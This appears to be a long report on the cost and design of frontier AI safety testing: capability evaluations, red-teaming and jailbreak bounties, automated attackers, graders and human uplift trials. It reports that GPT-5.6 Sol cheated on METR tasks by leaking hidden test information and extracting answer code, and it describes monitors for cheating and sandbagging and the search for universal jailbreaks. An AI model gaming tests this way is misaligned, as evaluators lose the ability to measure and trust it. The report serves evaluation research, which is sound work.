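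The researchers compared four models to show why tests should measure both knowledge and refusals. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they measured knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored highest, each answering 70% to 75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Testing only knowledge would have missed this difference, and testing only refusals would have rated o1 the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored far lower on knowledge.

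Testing a model both with and without safeguards does not double the cost of a round. The long agent tasks mainly need to be run on the version without safeguards, which may cost little extra to make because it often already exists as an earlier stage of training. The final version needs refusal tests, which are shorter. But the developer has to keep the more dangerous version secure and give any outside testers access to it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without the usual restrictions.

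### When the model cheats

That evaluation, from June 2026, shows how a test can finish without giving a usable result. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On METR's standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model tested before it. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

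METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting those attempts as failures probably makes the model look weaker than it is. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is not reassuring, since it is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust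 measurement.

The evaluator still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The time-horizon test contributed little to this decision, though it cost as much to run as it would have for an honest model.

Cheating also makes the review more expensive, because reviewers have to spend time on every suspicious run and the tester may have to repair the tasks and run them again. METR believes that the instructions in the scaffold and the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Loopholes are common in public tests. Ndzomga cites a review that found seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks let an agent pass without the relevant ability or gave credit for wrong answers.

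Automated monitors can do part of the review. METR has improved the monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. In its experiments, how well monitors detected misbehaviour depended on how strong the monitoring model was compared with the agent. If that holds for cheating, a cheap older model may miss cheating by the newest one, and testers would have to pay for a frontier model as the monitor too.

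### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of running a model at a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

How quickly prices fall depends heavily on the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that prices fell 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold for another, and a range of 10- to 1,000-fold for tokens at constant performance. Even at the lowest of these rates, the cost of a test would fall by more than two-thirds in a year.

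If the price fell 13-fold in a year, the $36,000 test would then cost about $2,700, but only on a newer, cheaper model that gets the same score. A developer with a new frontier model has to test that model at its own running cost, usually at the highest reasoning setting, and on tasks hard enough to challenge it. If the tasks and the tokens per run both grew tenfold in a year, and the best model's price per token stayed the same, the $36,000 test would cost $360,000.

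In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI said the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But he expected thorough evaluation of the newest abilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Reasoning models do better when more money is spent running them, so a cheap test may underestimate what they can do.

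Cottier saw the falling price as a reason to pay for the expensive tests. Testing a frontier model can give warning of new abilities that other models will soon offer to many more people at a much lower price. Falling prices mainly help developers when they test smaller models or rerun an old test on a cheaper model for comparison.

### Smaller test sets

Testers can also use fewer tasks. This works well for static tests, in which a model answers each question once, because many questions in large static tests measure much the same thing. Researchers shortened MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Hugging Face reports that others cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of static tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order.

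Agent tests usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so there is less to cut, but each task needs a long run. Ndzomga found that keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved works on most of these tests. A task that nearly every agent solves or fails does little to show which agent is better. If *p* is the chance of success on a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but under 0.05 when *p* is 95%, so the harder task gives about as much information as five of the easier ones.

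Ndzomga tested the rule on benchmarks covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, roughly a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. The shortened tests ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the full tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on average and 0.87 at worst (1 would be a perfect match). Choosing the same number of tasks at random gave correlations as low as 0.54.

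The saving disappears if the tester also wants reliable results. With the median reduction of 58%, a shortened test costs 42% as much as the original, but running each task eight times instead of once raises that to 3.4 times the original cost. For the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, the total would be about $15,000 per model, compared with $4,400 for running the full tests once.

For safety testing, the bigger drawback is that the shortened tests predict scores much less well than rankings. The best predictions from the methods Ndzomga compared explained 90% of the variation in full scores under favourable conditions, but only 65% when the agents used a scaffold that was new to the method. He therefore advises against using shortened tests for absolute claims about ability. Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold requires such a claim. The rule also removes the hardest tasks,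 which may be the ones that would reveal a dangerous ability.

Shortened tests suit the quick checks that developers run on updates, because these checks rank a new version against the last one that went through full testing. However, the models that a shortened test ranks in the wrong order are likely to be close in performance, as successive versions often are. A developer could allow for this by treating a near tie as an improvement and running the full test.

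The method also needs at least five to ten full evaluations of earlier agents before it can choose the tasks, and closer to 15 for stable results. A big jump in ability can make the selection out of date. Ndzomga then recommends a full run, followed by either a new selection or a decision that the test is saturated.

### Frequent tests and deep dives

OpenAI similarly divides its capability testing between automated tests and expert checks. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it had built a growing set of automated "scalable evaluations" to keep up with more frequent model improvements, and that experts would continue to do "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

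Dividing the work between automated tests and in-depth expert reviews keeps the recurring cost of each release low and leaves experts' limited time for the harder question of whether the scores are meaningful. In a review, experts might find that a model passed the automated test by cheating, that a scaffold was holding it back, or that the tasks no longer resembled the danger they were meant to represent.

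OpenAI has since found such a gap. In November 2026 it reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set, Faisal writes. In a safety test, this kind of error is less worrying than its opposite because it makes a model look more capable than it is. A deep dive most needs to catch the opposite error, in which poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance hides an ability.

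The 2025 announcement gives no schedule for the deep dives. If OpenAI carried one out every six months while releasing a model every eight weeks, it would release about three models for each expert check and have to rely on the automated tests for two of them.

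## Red-teaming with experts and with automated attackers

Red-teaming has no fixed end point, unlike an automated capability test, which ends when the model has attempted every task. The attackers are looking for unknown failures, so the developer has to decide how much searching is enough. Much of the search is for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without any redesign.

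### A campaign from start to finish

A red-teaming campaign begins with choosing which harms to test for. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names three scenarios: a break-in to industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. For biology, OpenAI worked with outside experts to map the steps an attacker would have to complete. It also wrote four scenarios about novel threats, which led to six new tasks that stand in for the dangerous work. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had also held a two-day workshop on such threats with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. The workshop took about 400 hours of senior people's time, but most of that work doesn't have to be repeated for each model because the same scenarios can serve several.

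The scenarios also determine which jailbreaks matter. A serious cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens to hundreds of steps. If an attacker needs an hour of new work at each step to get past the safeguards, a 100-step attack takes 100 hours of jailbreaking. A universal jailbreak removes nearly all of that work, so OpenAI focuses on finding universal jailbreaks and worries less about one-off failures.

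The developer then recruits people to test the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists try out their own scenarios and score how much the model helped. They often use a version that answers even harmful requests. Outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews anything they want to publish. It offers them money or free use of its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

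In a bug bounty, by contrast, participants earn a reward only if they find something. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty in spring 2025 for which people had to apply for an invitation and show experience in red-teaming or finding jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak.

Red-teamers usually get more access than a real attacker would have. For GPT-5.6, four private firms used a connection that behaved like the public product, but they could also read the reasoning of the model that screens conversations and immediately see how the classifiers, smaller models that flag dangerous content, had labelled each message. This extra access makes the search for jailbreaks faster. An ordinary attacker may be unable to find the same jailbreaks without it, but if the testers find none, that is stronger evidence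 that the safeguards work.

OpenAI judges a reported jailbreak by first checking whether it produces forbidden answers on several examples. It then runs promising ones on long hacking benchmarks, because a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may also make the model worse at the task. One jailbreak that OpenAI found by automated search barely affected performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

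Biology reports are harder to judge because nobody can safely test whether the answer works. When biosecurity experts red-teamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for Anthropic in 2025, some saw improved knowledge of parts of the weapons process, while others stressed the number of critical failures. A single expert could have given either view, so developers need to pay several to review the same material.

The last steps are to fix the weakness and test again. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the same jailbreak in OpenAI's first internal campaign and none after further fixes. That last result applies only to that jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute attacked the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds, between which OpenAI made fixes, and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each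 one by launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

Testers also have to check that a fix has not made the safeguards too strict. SecureBio, an outside tester that specialises in biology, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they let through 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

Red-teaming takes time. The four private firms got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI published the system card 36 days later, on 9 July. That is nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's usual eight-week interval between releases.

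### What human red-teaming costs

The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes classifiers that screen the user's questions and the model's answers. Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by finding a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, an average of about 16 hours each, and nobody succeeded. Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute attacked other prototypes.

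In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got the system to answer all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

| Campaign | People | Effort | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers (Anthropic) | 183 | Over 3,000 hours in two months | Up to $15,000 |
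| Public demonstration, 2025 (Anthropic) | 339 | About 3,700 hours in a week | $55,000 among four entrants |
| Invited bounty, 2025 (Anthropic) | | | Up to $25,000 per universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, 2026 (Anthropic) | One firm | About 74 hours | |
| GPT-5.6 safeguards, 2026 (OpenAI) | Four firms | Over a month | |

If a skilled red-teamer costs $100 to $200 an hour, the 3,000 hours on the prototype would be worth $300,000 to $600,000, and the 74 hours on Fable 5.1 $7,400 to $14,800. These figures leave out the cost of the developer's own staff, who write the questions, judge the reports and repair the safeguards.

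Public contests are much cheaper. At the same rates, the 3,700 hours of the demonstration would have cost $370,000 to $740,000, but Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 an hour, and most participants earned nothing. The organiser also pays least when the safeguards hold. But it cannot choose who takes part or how long they keep trying. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have seen no failures.

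Rewards for biology jailbreaks have stayed in the tens of thousands of dollars. F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI set a top prize of $25,000 for a bounty on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and interprets the offer as a sign that OpenAI thought a universal jailbreak might exist. That seems right, since OpenAI would have had little reason to run the bounty if it were sure none existed.

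### Which part recurs

Safeguards that sit outside the model can protect several models, so one long red-teaming campaign can cover all of them. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 with a shared safeguard design. It kept the same safeguards for updated versions of two of them in August and used them again in September for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in the GPT-6 family, bringing the total to seven model versions.

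If a developer spends 3,000 hours red-teaming the first of seven models and 74 hours on each of the others, the total is 3,444 hours, or about 490 per model. Seven 3,000-hour campaigns would take 21,000 hours. At $100 to $200 an hour, the shared safeguards reduce the cost from $2.1–4.2 million to $340,000–$690,000.

The real saving is smaller because some safeguards depend on the model. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal computations for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. Those computations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers for each model, and results from testing the old classifiers are weak evidence about the new ones.

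Testers also have to measure the model's own refusals again. OpenAI ran a fixed set of attacks against several models with the outside safeguards removed. On high-risk biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8% of the attacks, Astra 97.3%, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI chose attacks that had worked on earlier models. But it also shows that models in the same family, released within weeks of each other, can differ by more than 20 percentage points.

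A developer can reduce this work through design. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks. Anthropic therefore mainly has to test whether the classifiers detect these requests. After internal and external red-teaming, it judged the classifiers extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

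The cheapest repeat test is to replay old jailbreaks against the new model. OpenAI did this for Astra and found no material regressions. It then tried systematic variations of known attacks, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. OpenAI found further jailbreaks only when it searched for new techniques, and it worked to block them. If it had stopped after the two cheaper tests, it would have released Astra with those weaknesses.

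Stored attacks also become less useful for comparing models once the models resist nearly all of them. On one OpenAI test of resistance to instructions hidden in material from connected services, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 65% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. With Astra, OpenAI dropped that test and a related one because recent models were scoring at or near the maximum.

Some red-teaming costs depend on how long a model is on sale rather than on the number of models. OpenAI continues its automated attacks after release and keeps a team ready to respond to new jailbreaks. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, and its current policy (Anthropic, July 2026) lists red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence as continuing measures. Faster releases do not multiply these costs as long as the models share safeguards.

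### How automated red-teaming works

Automated red-teaming usually involves three models. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting a forbidden answer, and writes a message to the target, the model under test. The grader reads the target's reply and scores how harmful it is. The attacker uses the reply and the score to revise its approach and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit on attempts.

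Developers can also train the attacker on those scores. OpenAI built an attacker called GPT-Red with self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model improves by competing, and now trains its models to resist GPT-Red's attacks. This makes GPT-Red less reliable as a test, because a model may learn to withstand one attacker without becoming safer in general. OpenAI therefore took half the attacks in its fixed test set from an attacker that had played no part in training.

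As in capability tests, the number of attempts matters. On attacks that hide instructions in outside material, the share of attempts that OpenAI's models withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a model that withstands one attempt with probability *q* withstands all *n* attempts with probability *q*ⁿ. The chance of withstanding 100 attempts is then 2% at the older rate and 81% at Astra's, and Astra's chance of withstanding 1,000 is 12%.

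The main expense is computing. OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 to $2 an hour, that is $700,000 to $1.4 million, more than the labour in Anthropic's two-month bounty would have cost at professional rates. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra, but that figure covers only part of the work and leaves out the attacker's computing, so it does not show that the cost fell.

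More money can shorten an automated search in a way it cannot shorten a human campaign. A search that needs 700,000 GPU-hours takes 29 days on 1,000 chips and about three days on 10,000. The time saved is smaller in practice because each attack depends on what the attacker learned from the last one.

### Automated attackers compared with people

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The goal, due by 1 January 2027, covered the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed, but it met the goal on 6 October, according to its *Previous goals* (2026).

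Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human entries from bounties it had run on its biology classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions for each of three classifier generations, or 24 pairs. The system beat the best human entry on 23 pairs and tied on the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

This is strong evidence on speed, which matters for release schedules. A two-month bounty cannot finish within an eight-week release interval, but a two-day search can run several times, with repairs in between. The evidence on cost is weaker, because Anthropic published the times but not the computing bill or the staff time spent building the system. Anthropic also designed the comparison and judged the outcome itself, and in October it still planned to publish a fuller account.

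The result also doesn't show whether automated attackers are as good as people at finding new kinds of failure. Both sides worked on the same eight questions, so neither got credit for noticing a danger that Anthropic had left off the list. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as particularly strong at attacks that use human-like strategies, which suggests it may be better at extending known approaches than at inventing new ones.

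OpenAI's experience shows that people can still find what automated attackers miss. The UK AI Security Institute kept breaking GPT-5.6's safeguards even though OpenAI had made automated searching a large part of its own testing. With Astra, however, four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, while OpenAI's own searches found new ones. That difference may have come from access rather than method, because OpenAI's red-teamers could often read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the firms had more limited access.

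Developers still pay for both expert and automated red-teaming. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) covers outside red-teaming, adaptive automated attackers and a live bug bounty, all aimed at hidden instructions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) still lists bug bounties among the company's protections, even though the company's automated system has outperformed bug bounty participants.

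### Where graders err

Automated red-teaming is only as reliable as its grader. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the grader was a Claude model that counted an answer as harmful if it shared enough detail with an answer from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

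That error rate is low, but successful jailbreaks are also rare. Only four of 339 participants got through all eight questions, so a single wrong grade could have hidden a success or created a false one. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped at the last question.

A grader's false positives add up when the attacker has many attempts. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, there is a 63% chance that it will report at least one successful attack in 200 attempts, even if the target never fails. OpenAI warned about this effect in its multi-turn jailbreak test for GPT-5.6, where the target counts as safe only if it withstands every attempt. The target has to resist every attack and the grader has to score every answer correctly, so the results vary more as the number of attempts grows.

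An attacker that learns from the grader's scores may learn to fool the grader instead of breaking the target. OpenAI revised the grading in some of its GPT-Red tests to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to fool.

In cybersecurity, developers can avoid much of the problem by checking results with software, but in biology experts still have to read the answers that the grader flags. Automated attackers can produce flagged answers faster than people can review them. If a search yields 500 flagged answers and two experts each spend half an hour on every one, the review takes 500 hours of expert time and costs $50,000 to $100,000 at the rates above.

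## Running human uplift studies

An expert reading a model's answer about biology can judge whether it is correct and dangerous, but not whether an untrained person could carry it out. Human uplift studies test this directly by having people try. They are the hardest of the four testing jobs to repeat for each new model.

### How a trial works

Human uplift studies are usually randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the control group can use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so if the AI group succeeds clearly more often, the models are the likely reason. The control group has internet access because a would-be attacker already has it. If the control group had no access, researchers would credit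 the models with help that a search engine also gives.

The task also needs a measurable outcome, such as a sample that passes a laboratory check. If 10% of the control group and 25% of the AI group succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5.

A benchmark cannot give this number because it tests the model without a user. In early 2025, according to a post published by METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions in technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice a mistake in the answer, and still has to do the work by hand. Benchmarks can also underestimate the danger, because a determined person can question several models for hours and compare their answers.

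### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them by the hour. An independent statistician assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

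The AI group could use every frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on the control group's computers. The scientists who checked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

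The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The widest gap, in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed the pooled analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it is weaker evidence, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

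The trial was too small to detect a modest effect because the tasks were much harder than expected. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as this trial had. Detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, the METR post's example of a larger uplift, would take about 65 per group. A trial of Active Site's size can therefore detect a sudden jump in risk but would probably miss a gradual increase.

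The result contradicted most forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The median forecast was 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

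Sixty-five of the 77 experts answered again after seeing the trial's result. Asked about the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of an AI group and 5% of a control group succeeded, their median rose to 0.7%. A trial can change expert estimates of risk in either direction, though by less than one might expect from such a large and surprising result.

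Hong and colleagues suggest that the AI group had a low success rate because beginners could not elicit the models' knowledge. Forty per cent of the group never uploaded a photograph of their work, people who used the models more did no better on cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute more of the failure to the models. They found in the participants' conversations that the models had often given wrong advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If they are right, the same trial today could have a different result.

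### Cost and calendar time

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to the METR post, whose author helped run it. The cost comes to about $12,400 per participant, or $84 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. The author estimates that two well-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively.

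The comparison understates the relative cost of the trial, because a developer can run the same benchmark on the next model for the price of the computing, while a second trial needs new participants and another eight weeks. But benchmarks saturate, often within months, and then someone has to pay for a new one.

Most of the trial's costs were fixed, and the METR author argues that once participants are in place, letting them use one more model is straightforward. That works if researchers want to measure the models' combined effect. To measure each model's effect separately, they need a different group for each model, and with completion rates near 6%, each group has to be large.

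Time is a tighter constraint than money. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to METR, and they launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The eight weeks in the laboratory alone were longer than Anthropic's average gap of 54 days between main releases in 2026. Designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting had already taken most of a year. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session.

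### When the models change during a study

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. One of them had been preparing a cybersecurity trial with a public model when the model began to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. This person said "you're comparing apples and oranges" if that happens unnoticed in the middle of a three-month study.

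If a model is updated during a study, the damage to the results depends on who gets the new version. If only some of the AI group gets it, the researchers are no longer measuring a single treatment. If the whole group switches on the same day, the comparison with the control group still holds, but the result describes a mixture of models.

Active Site gave each new model to everyone in the AI group at the same time, with GPT-5 available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The result is a fair measure of that summer's frontier models as a set, but it can't be used to work out how much GPT-5 alone would help a beginner. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model would want to know the effect of that model alone.

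Several practitioners wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed snapshot of a model for the length of a study. This would prevent changes midway, but the results would be more dated because researchers would still be testing the snapshot after its successor had come out. For now, they have to choose between measuring an old model clearly and including newer models at the expense of clarity.

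People's skill with AI also changes over time. Someone who has never used AI may get little from it at first but might do much better after six months of practice. So if a second trial finds more uplift than the first, the reason could be better models, more practised users or both. Researchers also can't test a new model on the old participants, because they have already learned the tasks.

The control group gets harder to define each year. AI is now built into search engines and office software, so a control group without any AI is less and less representative of how people ordinarily work. A ban on AI is also hard to enforce, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

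Some researchers may respond by letting the control group use last year's AI tools. Each trial would then measure only the latest improvement. If each generation of models raised success by a fifth over the previous one, five consecutive trials might each find a small, statistically insignificant effect, even though success had risen 2.5-fold in total. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping an internet-only group in every trial avoids the problem but makes the comparison less realistic.

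### Cheaper designs

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common procedure that takes about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished.

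That difference means very little, because each group had only five people and staff helped those who got stuck. The researchers' useful findings came from watching the participants. In early sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT that worked by voice and video, and it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The problem went away when they switched to o1 with text. A pilot can find this kind of failure in a few days. The failure also shows that changing the interface could alter the uplift even if the model stayed the same.

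Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that running a trial for every release is not viable, since each takes weeks to months to design, approve, carry out and interpret. They recommend running one or a few large trials, finding exactly where AI helps people, and building automated tests of those points that developers can repeat on every new model.

Studies can also save money by leaving out the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

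This is the opposite of the Active Site result, although both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues graded answers, while Active Site graded physical results. A computer-based study can miss what goes wrong when someone with a correct answer tries to carry out the experiment.

It may also add little to what a developer learns from an ordinary benchmark. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a developer could have learned most of what the study measured by giving the questions to the model directly. The novices' scores mainly show how much of the model's ability untrained users manage to use. The study had the timing problem too, because Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through. The researchers added it, but only 11% of participants used it. They also had to stop collecting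 data on one benchmark early because a few participants had found its questions online.

The UK AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes internal studies in which novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. It also reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol. A protocol is a plan, so the second finding fits with Zhang and colleagues' result. The first is hard to reconcile with Active Site's result, and outsiders cannot explain the difference without knowing how long the institute's novices had or what counted as success. Paskov and colleagues found this to be a general problem, as three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

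### Trials since 2025

The largest later trial was in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 May, reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks.

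Most of the differences between participants with and without AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five points for people with technical training. Half of the AI group had a request refused at some point, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards, and an attacker with a jailbreak might get more help.

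| Study | Participants | Newest models | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | o1 | Four of five finished with AI, three of five without | December 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | February 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Claude Opus 4 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | February 2026 |
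| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Mostly no significant difference | May 2026 |

By the time RAND published its study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were already on the market. Twelve days later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model that could usually turn a known browser crash into a working attack. Attacking software autonomously is different from helping a novice do it, but it would be unwise to treat a trial of GPT-5 as reassurance about Mythos 5.

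A mentor from the nonprofit Active Site expects to have data from "a new 2026 novice uplift study" in biology, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a page that recruits fellows for a research training programme. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what share of the AI group would succeed if the earlier trial were repeated with newer models. The median prediction was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the 2025 models' mistakes had disappeared, so 7% may be too low.

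### Two trials a year

The METR author accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible and proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first. Developers would keep running benchmarks on each release, and the trials would check whether the benchmark scores mean what people think they do.

Suppose a trial in January finds little uplift from models that score 60% on a biology benchmark. A developer could reasonably rely on that result for a March model that scores 62%, but not for one that scores 85%, because no one has measured uplift from models that score that high.

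The strongest models had already beaten most experts on the best biology benchmarks before the Active Site trial began, so those benchmarks have little room left to show further progress, even when models stop making mistakes that hold beginners back. The trials would therefore be more useful as a source of new tests, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest. Rodriguez and colleagues have already done part of this without recruiting new volunteers, by using records from past participants to compare the advice they got in 2025 with the advice that 2026 models give.

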